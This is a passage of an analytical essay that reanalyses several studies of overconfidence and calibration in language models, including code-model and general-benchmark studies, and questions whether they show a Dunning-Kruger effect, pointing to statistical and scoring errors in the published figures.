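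| 200 to 430 | Clojure (430), Prolog (231), Elixir (205) |
| Under 200 | Dart (195), Dash (155), Racket (145), Erlang (141), Ada (118), Ceylon (90) |

With this many questions, luck in the scores is a minor problem. If a model's true accuracy varies between languages with a standard deviation of 15 points, luck accounts for at most about 2.5% of the variance in its measured scores. Luck matters more for the nine languages with fewer than 500 questions.

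The quality of the questions is a bigger worry. CodeNet contains problem descriptions and programs, not multiple-choice questions, so the questions, wrong options and answer key had to be written separately. The appendix's explanation of how this was done breaks off mid-sentence, after "For doing this scalably we". The number of options is also missing. "Scalably" suggests that a program wrote the questions, perhaps a language model. The question counts also suggest some filtering, because C is one of CodeNet's six biggest languages but has fewer questions than COBOL.

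If a language model did write the questions, it probably made more mistakes in languages it knew less well. Suppose the questions have four options each, and the answer key is wrong for 2% of the Python questions and 20% of the Ceylon ones. Another model that truly gets 80% right in both languages would score about 79% on Python and 65% on Ceylon. If it stated the same confidence in both, errors in the answer key alone would make it look 13 points more overconfident on Ceylon.

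### The six models and their two confidence scores

The six models were Mistral (7 billion parameters), Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4, a distilled DeepSeek model (70 billion parameters), and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The researchers collected absolute and relative confidence for each model.

The Microsoft researchers used Shrivastava and colleagues' relative method but left the model's own answers out of the prompt. Their prompt, given in the appendix, shows only the questions and asks the model to "decide which one you are more confident in answering". Shrivastava and colleagues had also tested a version without answers, which asked the model to pick the more difficult question. GPT-4o scored 81.9% with that version, compared with 84.0% using stated confidence. At least for GPT-4o, relative confidence collected without the answers may be worse than stated confidence, the simpler method it was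 meant to improve on.

The Microsoft prompt also asks for a reason, but the required format puts the choice first. If a model doesn't reason before replying, its explanation comes too late to affect the choice.

The study compared each question with five others picked at random, which is at the low end of what Shrivastava and colleagues tried. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method's advantage over combining several sampled answers grew from 2.2 points with five comparisons per question to 4.9 with fifteen, though for GPT-4o it stopped growing at ten.

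The appendix doesn't specify whether a Python question was paired only with other Python questions or with questions from all 37 languages. This matters because relative confidence can rank the languages only if the pairs include questions from different languages.

### What the paper reports

The abstract says that less competent models, and models working in rare languages, show a stronger bias. It also says that the strength of the bias is "proportionate to the competence of the models", which must mean inversely proportionate. The appendix has plots of each model across languages and of each language across models, and the researchers see the effect in every plot.

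They make one exception. For Mistral and Phi-3, the smallest models, the effect is "less apparent", because these models do badly overall and generally overestimate themselves. This need not contradict the claim that weaker models show a stronger bias, because that claim mixes the size of a model's average gap with how much the gap varies between languages. A small model can have a large average gap, as the inter-participant version predicts, but much the same gap in every language, and so show little of the intra-participant effect. If Mistral scores between 25% and 35% in nearly every language and its confidence stays flat, its gap can widen by only 10 points from its best language to its worst, compared with 45 points for a model whose scores range from 50% to 95%.

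The paper measures how rare a language is using published popularity rankings from GitHub, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and the TIOBE index. This is one of the study's better ideas because the rankings don't depend on the model's scores. If a model does badly on the Racket questions by chance, it will look more overconfident on Racket, but Racket won't also look rarer. The rankings also provide the independent measure of difficulty needed to test the intra-participant version of the effect.

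A language's popularity among programmers only roughly indicates how much of it a model saw in training. COBOL, for example, runs much old business software that its owners never put on the public web. If the questions about rare languages are worse, they will also lower accuracy on those languages, whichever ranking the researcher uses.

The researchers also treated personas, repeated samples and prompt wordings as participants, but these add little to the comparison of six models. Repeated samples add the least. On a test of this size, a model's average score over the 37 languages varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points, so the runs differ too little for their ranking to matter.

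The study also covers specialised models. These could in principle provide a stronger test, because extra training on a subject resembles the training packet on card puzzles that Kruger and Dunning gave their students. If a model's accuracy rose in one language and its confidence became more realistic only in that language, that would be evidence that skill and self-judgement go together.

But further training can also change how confident a model is about everything. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) compared two code models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuning could make the models more confident in programs that failed, and it didn't consistently improve how well their confidence separated working programs from broken ones. So a comparison between a specialised model and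 a general one needs to include languages outside the specialism as a control.

### The tables measure a different gap

The effect predicts that the overconfidence gap shrinks as performance rises. The paper's correlation tables use a different measure, absolute confidence minus relative confidence, and correlate it with performance. The correlation is positive, which by the paper's own account means that this difference grows as performance improves.

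How this relates to overconfidence is unclear, because neither quantity in the subtraction measures correctness. The invented figures below show the problem. A model is 50%, 70% and 90% accurate in three languages, and its relative confidence averages 50 in each, as it would if each pair came from a single language and the ratings were symmetrical.

| Stated confidence | Absolute minus relative | True overconfidence gap | Dunning-Kruger pattern? | Rank correlation in the paper's measure |
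|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 85, 90 | 30, 35, 40 | 30, 15, 0 | Yes | +1 |
| 50, 70, 90 | 0, 20, 40 | 0, 0, 0 | No | +1 |
| 52, 76, 100 | 2, 26, 50 | 2, 6, 10 | Reversed | +1 |
| 95, 95, 95 | 45, 45, 45 | 45, 25, 5 | Yes, and the strongest of the four | None |

A perfectly calibrated model gets the same correlation of +1 as a model with a clear Dunning-Kruger pattern. A model that states 95% confidence on everything has the steepest pattern but gets no correlation, because the difference never changes.

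If the pairs mixed languages, the correlation's sign is even harder to interpret, because relative confidence would also rise with accuracy. If the relative scores were 30, 50 and 70, the top row's differences would be 50, 35 and 20, and its correlation would change from +1 to −1. If they were 45, 50 and 55, the differences would all be 35, and there would be no correlation.

One could instead treat relative confidence as the more trustworthy score and the difference as a measure of how inflated stated confidence is. A positive correlation would then mean that inflation tends to be greater where performance is better, which is the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

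The most natural interpretation of the correlation is only that models state higher confidence in the languages they do better in. This holds if average relative confidence is about the same in every language, because subtracting it then changes nothing. The result is good news about the models, but it is compatible with the Dunning-Kruger effect, since confidence can rank the languages quite well and still fall by far fewer points than accuracy does from stronger to weaker languages.

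### One p-value for two different tests

In the tables, the rows for domains and models are identical, each with a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.775 and a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. A comparison of domains has 37 data points, one for each language, and a comparison of models has six, so the same correlation should have very different p-values.

The usual way to get a p-value for a Spearman correlation ρ on n data points is to calculate

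t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

and look the result up in a t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With ρ = 0.775, the term 1 − ρ² is 0.399.

| Data points | t | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (models) | 0.775 × √(4/0.399) = 2.45 | 0.07 |
| 37 (languages) | 0.775 × √(35/0.399) = 7.26 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 222 (every model in every language) | 0.775 × √(220/0.399) = 18.2 | about 10⁻⁴⁵ |

Only a count of 37 data points reproduces the published figure. With 36 languages it would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, and with 38 it would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

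The correlation itself also rules out six models. When no two models tie, Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, one for performance and one for the quantity being compared. For six models this becomes 1 − Σd²/35. A correlation of exactly 0.775 would need Σd² to be 7.875, but the sum of squared rank differences is always an even whole number. The nearest possible values are 8, which gives 0.771, and 6, which gives 0.829. Even a true 0.771 would not be significant. Of the 720 ways to order six models, 74 give a correlation at least that strong in one direction or the other, so the exact p-value is 0.10.

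Someone may have copied the row for domains into the row for models, or calculated both over languages after averaging across models. Either way, the tables contain no usable significance test for the claim that weaker models are more overconfident. The row for languages is at least consistent with its sample size, but it tests the difference between two kinds of confidence.

### What is left in the plots

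The case for either version of the effect therefore depends on the plots of perceived against actual performance, which are better evidence for the pattern within a model than between models.

Relative confidence has roughly the same average for every model, so a comparison between models would show the classic Dunning-Kruger pattern even if all six were perfectly calibrated. Low scorers would fall above the diagonal and high scorers below it.

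Absolute confidence doesn't have this defect, so only the plots that use it can show how weaker and stronger models differ. Each plot still has only six points, and the separate plots for the 37 languages aren't independent confirmations. If Mistral tends to state 90% whatever the question, it will be far above the diagonal in all of them.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, give some idea of how strong such habits are. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, one of them on scientific programming. The models answered yes or no. Those that said yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others (the typical correlation was about 0.5), and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Models' average confidence had little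 to do with their average accuracy, so weaker models will usually have larger gaps between the two. This makes the inter-participant pattern likely but also rather uninformative, since each gap mostly reflects how often the model is wrong and how its developer trained it to express confidence.

The plots are better evidence for the effect within one model than between models. Accuracy probably varies a lot across the 37 languages, and luck is too small to create the pattern. Comparing a model with itself also cancels out any style its developer gave it. If the points for absolute confidence match their description in the paper, these models' confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy as the language gets rarer. This is the intra-participant version of the effect as defined in the paper. The main alternative explanation is that the questions on rare languages are faulty, or harder in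 some way unrelated to the language.

Some of the languages overlap, which weakens this evidence a little. For example, Bash and Dash are versions of nearly the same scripting language, and TypeScript is JavaScript with added type checks.

### When the model has to write the program

The code-generation test used MultiPL-E, a benchmark that translates Python exercises into other languages. The test covered eight languages, too few to distinguish its rank correlation of 0.73 from the 0.775 for multiple choice, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.95. The 0.73 is also slightly odd, because Spearman's formula for eight untied languages can give 0.714 or 0.738 but nothing in between. Either there were ties, someone rounded loosely, or the calculation used something other than the eight languages. If it used the same difference between absolute and relative confidence,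 it provides no more evidence about the overconfidence gap than the main tables do.

There is also some doubt about which languages these were. The paper lists Prolog among the eight, but none of the MultiPL-E subsets on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face is named Prolog. One is named "pl", a file extension that Prolog and Perl share, and there it probably means Perl. If the researchers ran Perl exercises under the label Prolog, one of the languages they treated as rare is fairly common.

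Rathnasuriya and Yang have studied self-judgement in real programming directly, so the doubt about it doesn't depend on this test. They had four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write Python programs, ran them, and checked whether signs of uncertainty could identify the failures. In one example, the model's average token probability was about the same for a correct program that compares every pair of numbers in a list and a wrong one that compares only neighbouring numbers.

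To predict which programs would fail, the researchers tested 17 signals taken during or after writing, such as token probabilities, disagreement between samples and another model's verdict. The best signal for each model and benchmark had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, CodeLlama passed only 34% of the exercises, against 70% to 78% for the other three models. But its uncertainty just before it began to write predicted failure better than the same signal did for the others, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.53 to 0.59. On the other benchmark, CodeLlama was again the least accurate, and a similar signal did slightly worse than chance. Four models are too few to settle whether weaker code models judge their programs worse, but these results show no sign of a consistent link.

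Rathnasuriya and Yang also adjusted the models' confidence to match how often programs passed, which brought average confidence much closer to the pass rate. But the adjusted scores predicted success hardly any better than the benchmark's overall pass rate did. A model adjusted this way would no longer count as overconfident, but it would be about as bad as before at telling which of its programs were broken.

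### Three explanations the paper leaves open

The Microsoft researchers don't claim to know why the pattern appears. Models may overrate themselves because of the dual burden that Kruger and Dunning proposed for people, or because of some other mechanism. Or the pattern may be purely statistical.

Flat confidence is the only statistical cause that could produce the pattern across languages, because the test is too long for luck to produce it.

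Moran and Whiting's results suggest a possible alternative mechanism. On factual questions, their models largely agreed on which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. After adjusting for overall differences in accuracy, knowing which of two models was more confident barely helped predict which would succeed. The models' confidence seemed to reflect how hard a question was for language models in general.

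Suppose that is also true of programming questions, and a typical model gets 60% of Fortran questions right. A weak model that gets 40% right would state about 60% confidence and be overconfident by 20 points, while a strong model that gets 80% right would be underconfident by 20 points. Between models, this would look just like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the weak model would be no worse than the strong one at judging its own answers, because neither would be judging them. This is a guess for code, because the statistical assumptions behind this part of Moran and Whiting's analysis failed on their scientific programming questions.

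The Microsoft team may already have the data to test whether models judge their own answers less accurately in rare languages, as Kruger and Dunning's explanation predicts. Six models each answered 29,321 questions, which makes about 176,000 answers, each with a stated confidence and marked right or wrong. The same records would give the correlation between the true gap and accuracy, language by language, and the correct figures for the six models.

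No later version includes them. Microsoft's January 2026 record for *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* lists the October 2025 preprint and has no entries for a journal, a conference or attached files. Other researchers have begun to cite the result as established. Ghosh and Panday describe the study as "demonstrating similar effects in code generation models", although most of it, including the tables with the duplicated row, concerns multiple-choice questions.

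Rare languages have become easier for models, so repeating the study on current models would not fully reproduce its conditions. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on writing code in R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket, all but R among the Microsoft team's 37. The open models solved more than half the tasks at the first attempt in 20 of 30 combinations of model, language and benchmark, and in several cases the results were close to those for Python and Java. If a model's accuracy now varies less between languages, the effect will look weaker even if the model is no better at judging its own performance. A new test would need languages that are still hard for models. The same paper found much worse results on Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that training data contains almost no code in them.

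## Both versions applied to four general-purpose models, and what other studies measured

The code-model paper's tables leave out the gap between confidence and accuracy. Ghosh and Panday publish confidence and accuracy for every model on every question set, so anyone can calculate the gap and test both versions of the effect. They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

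The four models each answered 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, for a total of 24,000 trials. MMLU (academic subjects), ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) are multiple choice, while TriviaQA asks factual questions without answer options. Each model could reason for up to 8,192 tokens before replying, and the researchers set the temperature to zero to make the replies as repeatable as possible.

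Ghosh and Panday conclude that the weakest model, Kimi K2, was also the most overconfident. They call this "compelling evidence for Dunning-Kruger-like patterns", which is a claim about the inter-participant version.

### Weaker and stronger models

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 points |
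| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 points |

The correlation between accuracy and the gap is −0.98. But a regression of confidence on accuracy has a slope of −0.02, so confidence barely changes with accuracy across the four models. Because the gap is confidence minus accuracy, its slope is therefore about −1. Kimi K2's gap is very large because its measured accuracy is very low. Its stated confidence is unremarkable, and lower than that of either Gemini model.

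Nearly all of the correlation comes from Kimi K2, which scored 48 points below the next model. Among the other three, the correlation weakens to −0.46 and the gap doesn't shrink steadily as accuracy rises. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate but had a larger gap than Claude Haiku 4.5. Its calibration error was also higher (0.185 versus 0.122), although Ghosh and Panday write that better-performing models showed "progressively better calibration".

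The paper's significance tests compare the models' accuracy, so they don't test for the Dunning-Kruger effect. The t-statistic of 77 for Kimi K2 against Gemini Pro shows only that one scored much higher than the other. A test of the inter-participant version has only four data points, one per model. Even if the models fell in exactly the predicted order, the rank correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The actual order differs from the predicted one by one swap, which gives a correlation of −0.8 and a p-value of 0.33.

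The results are similar on each benchmark separately. On ARC, the gaps fall in the predicted order. On TriviaQA they do too, except that Haiku and Flash tie at 42.3 points. On MMLU and HellaSwag, Haiku is out of order, with a smaller gap than the more accurate Gemini Pro. Kimi K2 has the lowest accuracy and the largest gap on all four benchmarks.

### Each model across the four benchmarks

For the intra-participant version, the four benchmarks serve as domains. The table gives each model's accuracy, with its gap in brackets, and the slope of its confidence on its accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that confidence rises by as much as accuracy does.

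| Model | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Slope, all four | Slope without TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1 (17.8) | 92.0 (7.9) | 89.4 (9.0) | 60.3 (39.6) | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.1 (7.8) | 92.6 (1.1) | 82.9 (−8.9) | 45.9 (42.3) | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0 (34.9) | 88.3 (11.2) | 76.0 (19.8) | 57.2 (42.3) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 39.3 (56.1) | 43.6 (54.5) | 6.6 (85.0) | 3.9 (94.0) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

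All four slopes are close to zero, so every model passes the test for the intra-participant version. The Gemini models and Kimi K2 pass because their confidence barely varies. For example, Gemini Pro's average confidence was 99.9% on both ARC, where it got 92% right, and TriviaQA, where it got 60% right.

Claude Haiku was different. Its average confidence ranged from 74% to 94%, but didn't track its accuracy when TriviaQA was included. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks alone, its confidence rose almost as much as its accuracy, and the intra-participant pattern almost disappeared. Three data points are very few, but Haiku's result clearly depends on TriviaQA.

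Ghosh and Panday don't describe how they decided whether a free answer on TriviaQA, such as "the US", matched "United States of America". If the script accepted only exact matches, it marked some correct answers wrong for every model. All four models had their lowest accuracy and their largest gap on TriviaQA, so any such error would make the effect look stronger.

Haiku was about equally accurate on HellaSwag and MMLU, but it was underconfident on HellaSwag and overconfident by 8 points on MMLU. Ghosh and Panday interpret the underconfidence as a sign of awareness like the humility of human experts. Greater expertise is an unlikely explanation given the similar accuracy, and something about the HellaSwag questions seems to have lowered Haiku's confidence.

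### Kimi K2 scored far below chance

Kimi K2's score of 6.6% on HellaSwag is more than 16 standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing. A genuine score that low would require the model to identify many of the right endings and choose others.

Moonshot's own results are completely different. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives these scores for the base model, the version before Moonshot trained it to follow instructions:

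| Benchmark | Kimi K2 in Ghosh and Panday | Kimi K2 base model, Moonshot | Share of replies credited, if Moonshot's figure is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.3% | 87.8% | 45% |
| ARC | 43.6% | 95.7% (harder subset only) | 46% |
| HellaSwag | 6.6% | 94.6% | 7% |
| TriviaQA | 3.9% | 85.1% | 5% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the model was as accurate as Moonshot reports and that Ghosh and Panday's script marked a share of its replies wrong regardless of their content.

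The two sets of tests differ in method. Moonshot put five worked examples in the prompt for every benchmark here except ARC. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, it checked which option the model gave the highest probability, so there was no written reply for a script to misread. These differences could change a score by several points, but they could hardly explain a gap of 88.

Ghosh and Panday don't specify which version of Kimi K2 they used, but the choice of version doesn't explain the scores either. The instruction-tuned version scored 89.5% on MMLU in Moonshot's tests. NVIDIA lists 94.4% for the reasoning version, K2 Thinking, on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

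A scoring failure is therefore the most likely explanation. The model may have run out of tokens before answering. Kimi allowed 96,000 tokens of reasoning on several hard benchmarks in its own tests of K2 Thinking, 12 times Ghosh and Panday's limit, though few HellaSwag questions should need that much. Or the model may have written out the ending it chose when the script expected a letter. This second explanation fits the confidence figures better, because a reply cut off early would usually lack a confidence rating too. Checking the raw replies, or counting how many the script could read, would settle the question.

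Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a milder form of the same problem. It scored 62% on MMLU when Ghosh and Panday let it reason first, but a preview version scored 90.1% without reasoning in Moonshot's comparison. At 90% accuracy, its MMLU gap would be about 7 points instead of 35.

Replacing Kimi K2's accuracy with Moonshot's figures, while keeping its measured confidence, raises its mean accuracy to 90.8% and reduces its gap to 5 points. The most overconfident of the four models becomes the best calibrated, but the slope of the gap across the four models is still about −0.9. Because confidence varies so little across the models, the study would have reported a Dunning-Kruger effect whether Kimi K2 was the worst model or the best.

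### Two impossible standard deviations

The confidence figures also contain an error. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 have mean m, their standard deviation can be at most √(m(100 − m)), which occurs when every rating is 0 or 100. For Gemini Pro's mean of 99.5, the limit is 7.1, but the paper reports 16.1. For Claude Haiku's mean of 86.0, the limit is 34.7, but the paper reports 41.0.

Either the paper misprints these values or some of the ratings were outside the scale. A script that looks for a number in a reply could pick up the wrong one. Recording a single year, such as 1912, as a confidence rating would by itself give 6,000 replies a standard deviation of about 23 but raise their mean by only 0.3 points, so the averages may be nearly right. But the 41.0 is impossible, so it can't be evidence, as Ghosh and Panday claim, that Haiku adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question.

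The paper also gives the correlation between confidence and correctness across each model's answers, which helps show whether weaker models are worse at judging their own answers. The rank correlations are safer to use because a few stray ratings hardly affect them. They are 0.16 for Kimi K2, 0.17 for both Haiku and Flash, and 0.09 for Gemini Pro. All are weak, and the most accurate model has the lowest. The scoring problem makes Kimi K2's figure hard to interpret, but nothing here suggests that the weaker models were worse at judging their own answers.

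### A "Dunning-Kruger" measure that ranks stronger models as worse

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions they were unlikely to have seen. A program combined facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, using logical rules. For example, from "Kyoto is in Japan" and the fact that something is in Kyoto, it could derive that the thing is in Japan. GPT-4o then turned the results into 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question, explained its reasoning and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

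The researchers also paid people on the survey site Prolific to answer questions from a subset of 2,000. The payment rule gave them the best chance of a bonus if they stated their confidence honestly.

| Participant | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Confidence gradient | Predicted accuracy at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points | 1.36 | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points | 0.67 | 65% |
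| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points | 1.46 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points | 2.57 | 80% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points | 2.77 | 86% |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points | about 0.5 | 81% |

The gaps for the models range from about 20 to 60 points, while people of similar accuracy were overconfident by only 4. (The human figures leave out 43 of 588 participants, who had stated less than 50% confidence on at least half of their questions. Including everyone would make the human gap slightly smaller.)

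Across the five models, confidence has a slope of −0.02 on accuracy, the same as in Ghosh and Panday's data. The inter-participant version therefore holds, again because confidence barely changes with accuracy, and again with one very weak model at the low end of the accuracy range. GPT-3.5 scored 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Five repeat runs gave nearly identical answers, so chance isn't the cause. A model that tends to say "no" when it can't confirm a fact would score this badly if most of the correct answers were "yes".

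Sun and colleagues test for the Dunning-Kruger effect with the confidence gradient, which is how many points accuracy falls for each point that stated confidence falls, rather than with this comparison. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it was completely sure. When it was 90% sure, the fitted line puts its accuracy at about 54%, so its overconfidence grew from 20 points to 36. People's accuracy fell from 81% when they were completely sure to 54% when they were 50% sure, so they went from 19 points of overconfidence to slight underconfidence. Sun and colleagues call the models' steep gradient a stark form of the effect. They conclude that more advanced models show the effect more strongly, since o1 and GPT-4o have the steepest gradients.

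This measure tests neither version because it sorts a model's answers by confidence, while both versions sort by accuracy. The intra-participant version sorts a model's domains, and the inter-participant version sorts models. The label has already caused confusion, since *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites the same result as an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern.

A steep gradient is also partly a good thing. When o1 lowers its confidence by ten points, its chance of being right falls by about 28, so a user who knows this can treat "90%" as a serious warning. When Llama 3.2 lowers its confidence by the same amount, its accuracy falls by only 7 points. The gap between its confidence and accuracy hardly changes, so the gradient makes it look the least affected of the five models, although its confidence is much less informative than o1's. A model whose confidence was unrelated to its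 accuracy would have a gradient of zero and look even less affected.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model cannot detect what was missing from its training data. A person asked about a Roman emperor may remember that she knows little Roman history, but a model picks the answer that best fits the data it was trained on. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and constant confidence would produce the same gaps.

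In a second experiment, the researchers measured how the models' confidence affects people. Participants answered questions, then saw a model's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose by about 6 points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence roughly doubled. Their overconfidence nearly tripled if they also saw how confident the model was. When the model was 80% to 90% confident, its answers didn't improve people's accuracy but still made them more overconfident.

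### Sorting by confidence or by accuracy

Psychologists had met the same difficulty decades earlier. In one line of research, they sorted people's judgments by the true probability of an event and found underconfidence, while in another they sorted by stated confidence and found overconfidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalyzes three studies and shows that both results can come from the same data. The paper reproduces them with a model in which people's judgments are accurate except for random error.

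A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's confidence and its true chance of being right both average 75% across a large set of questions. They vary by the same amount from question to question, and their correlation is 0.5. Each is then, on average, only half as far from 75% as the other:

| Questions selected | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | Result |
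|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | 95% | 85% | Overconfident by 10 |
| 55% confidence | 55% | 65% | Underconfident by 10 |
| 95% chance of being right | 85% | 95% | Underconfident by 10 |
| 55% chance of being right | 65% | 55% | Overconfident by 10 |

Sorting a model's results by confidence shows overconfidence where its confidence is high, while sorting the same results by accuracy shows overconfidence where its accuracy is low, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Only sorting by accuracy tests for the Dunning-Kruger effect, because the effect is a claim about poor performance.

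Multiplying the gradient, which is the slope of accuracy on confidence, by the slope of confidence on accuracy gives r², the square of their correlation, which can't exceed 1. A gradient above 1, like GPT-4o's, therefore guarantees that confidence changes less than accuracy when answers are sorted by accuracy. But a gradient below 1 doesn't guarantee that confidence changes more. By a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, Llama 3.2 was about 2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, o1 about 3 points, and people about 9 points. People's confidence therefore also changed much too little with accuracy, even though their gradient suggested almost no Dunning-Kruger effect.

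Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who explain overconfidence as a regression effect seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what cognitive psychologists first set out to explain. The objection matters less for the overall gaps in Sun and colleagues' study, which are averages over all of a model's answers, without sorting. Random error that cancels out on average can't explain why a model is 94% confident and 63% accurate.

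### Eleven models in the May 2026 calibration study

Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in their study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They didn't test for the Dunning-Kruger effect, but their appendix gives enough figures to do so.

Four of the six question sets are suitable: BoolQ (true-or-false trivia), SciQ (science), SAT-EN (reading comprehension) and LSAT-AR (law-school logic). In the fifth, HaluEval, the models only rate answers supplied to them, so all eleven models have the same "accuracy" of 52%. The sixth, LifeEval, needs separate treatment.

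The table gives rounded averages over the four sets, weighted equally. The confidence slope is again the change in a model's confidence per point of accuracy across the sets. The last column is Michael and colleagues' measure of the hard-easy effect on LifeEval.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Confidence slope | Hard-easy effect on LifeEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 95% | 81% | −14 | −0.24 | 0.19 |
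| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 96% | 2 | −0.35 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 95% | 1 | −0.55 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 94% | 1 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81% | 84% | 3 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80% | 88% | 8 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 88% | 10 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 79% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 90% | 14 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 72% | 77% | 5 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
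| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 89% | 19 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

The correlation between accuracy and the gap is −0.75, which is consistent with the inter-participant version, but it depends heavily on the logic set, which has only 86 usable questions. Four models got at least 95% of those right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. Without the logic questions, the correlation weakens to −0.49. Without the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, as well, it is −0.06.

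The models with the smallest and largest gaps also suggest that developers train models to express confidence differently. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were equally accurate, but o3 was underconfident by 14 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly overconfident. Claude Haiku 3 was less accurate than Llama 3.1 70B but had a much smaller gap.

In the intra-participant version, all eleven models have confidence slopes far below 1. The result is most informative for the seven that did poorly on the logic questions. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on the logic questions and got 36% right, but stated 79% confidence on the reading questions and got 93% right. The negative slopes of the top four models mean little, because their accuracy varied by at most about 14 points across the four sets. These slopes result mainly from high confidence on BoolQ, whose questions have two options, while those in the other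 sets have four or five.

According to *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Wen and colleagues found that larger models, like people, were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, whereas smaller models were overconfident on both. The results for small models agree with this finding. In Michael and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that wasn't underconfident on the science and reading questions.

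### What LifeEval adds

LifeEval, the test on ages at death, shows more cleanly how confidence responds to difficulty, because its questions differ only in the person's sex and current age and in how close the prediction has to be. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the highest chance of success any prediction could have. This avoids the problem of identifying hard questions by the tested model's own mistakes. The life tables also give the exact chance that each prediction is right, so luck can't affect the accuracy figure.

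The last column of the table shows how much overconfidence grows as difficulty rises. A value of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The average was 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, at 1.00, was about as confident that it could predict an age at death to within a year as to within 20 years.

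Some of the best results may reflect memory of the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for knowledge of specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of such knowledge in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and less than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 itself. The two Claude models also have low values, 0.18 and 0.33, so flat confidence isn't inevitable in a language model.

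The intra-participant pattern also isn't a fixed property of a model. Ghosh and Panday describe the Gemini models as rigid because their confidence stayed between 95% and 99% whatever their accuracy. But on LifeEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 53% and its average chance of success was 54%. Michael and colleagues' prompt asked for an honest probability, and the questions made the difficulty obvious. A model may therefore show the pattern on trivia but hardly at all on a task where the difficulty of each question is clear.

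The models were about equally good at the predictions, all scoring between 48% and 55% when the best possible average was 57%. But Haiku 3 was overconfident by 27 points, while o3 wasn't overconfident. Kruger and Dunning expected skill at a task to go together with skill at judging one's answers, and here it didn't. LifeEval isn't a fair test of their explanation, though, because predicting that someone will live to about 80 takes little knowledge, while judging the chance of being within five years requires knowing how widely lifespans vary.

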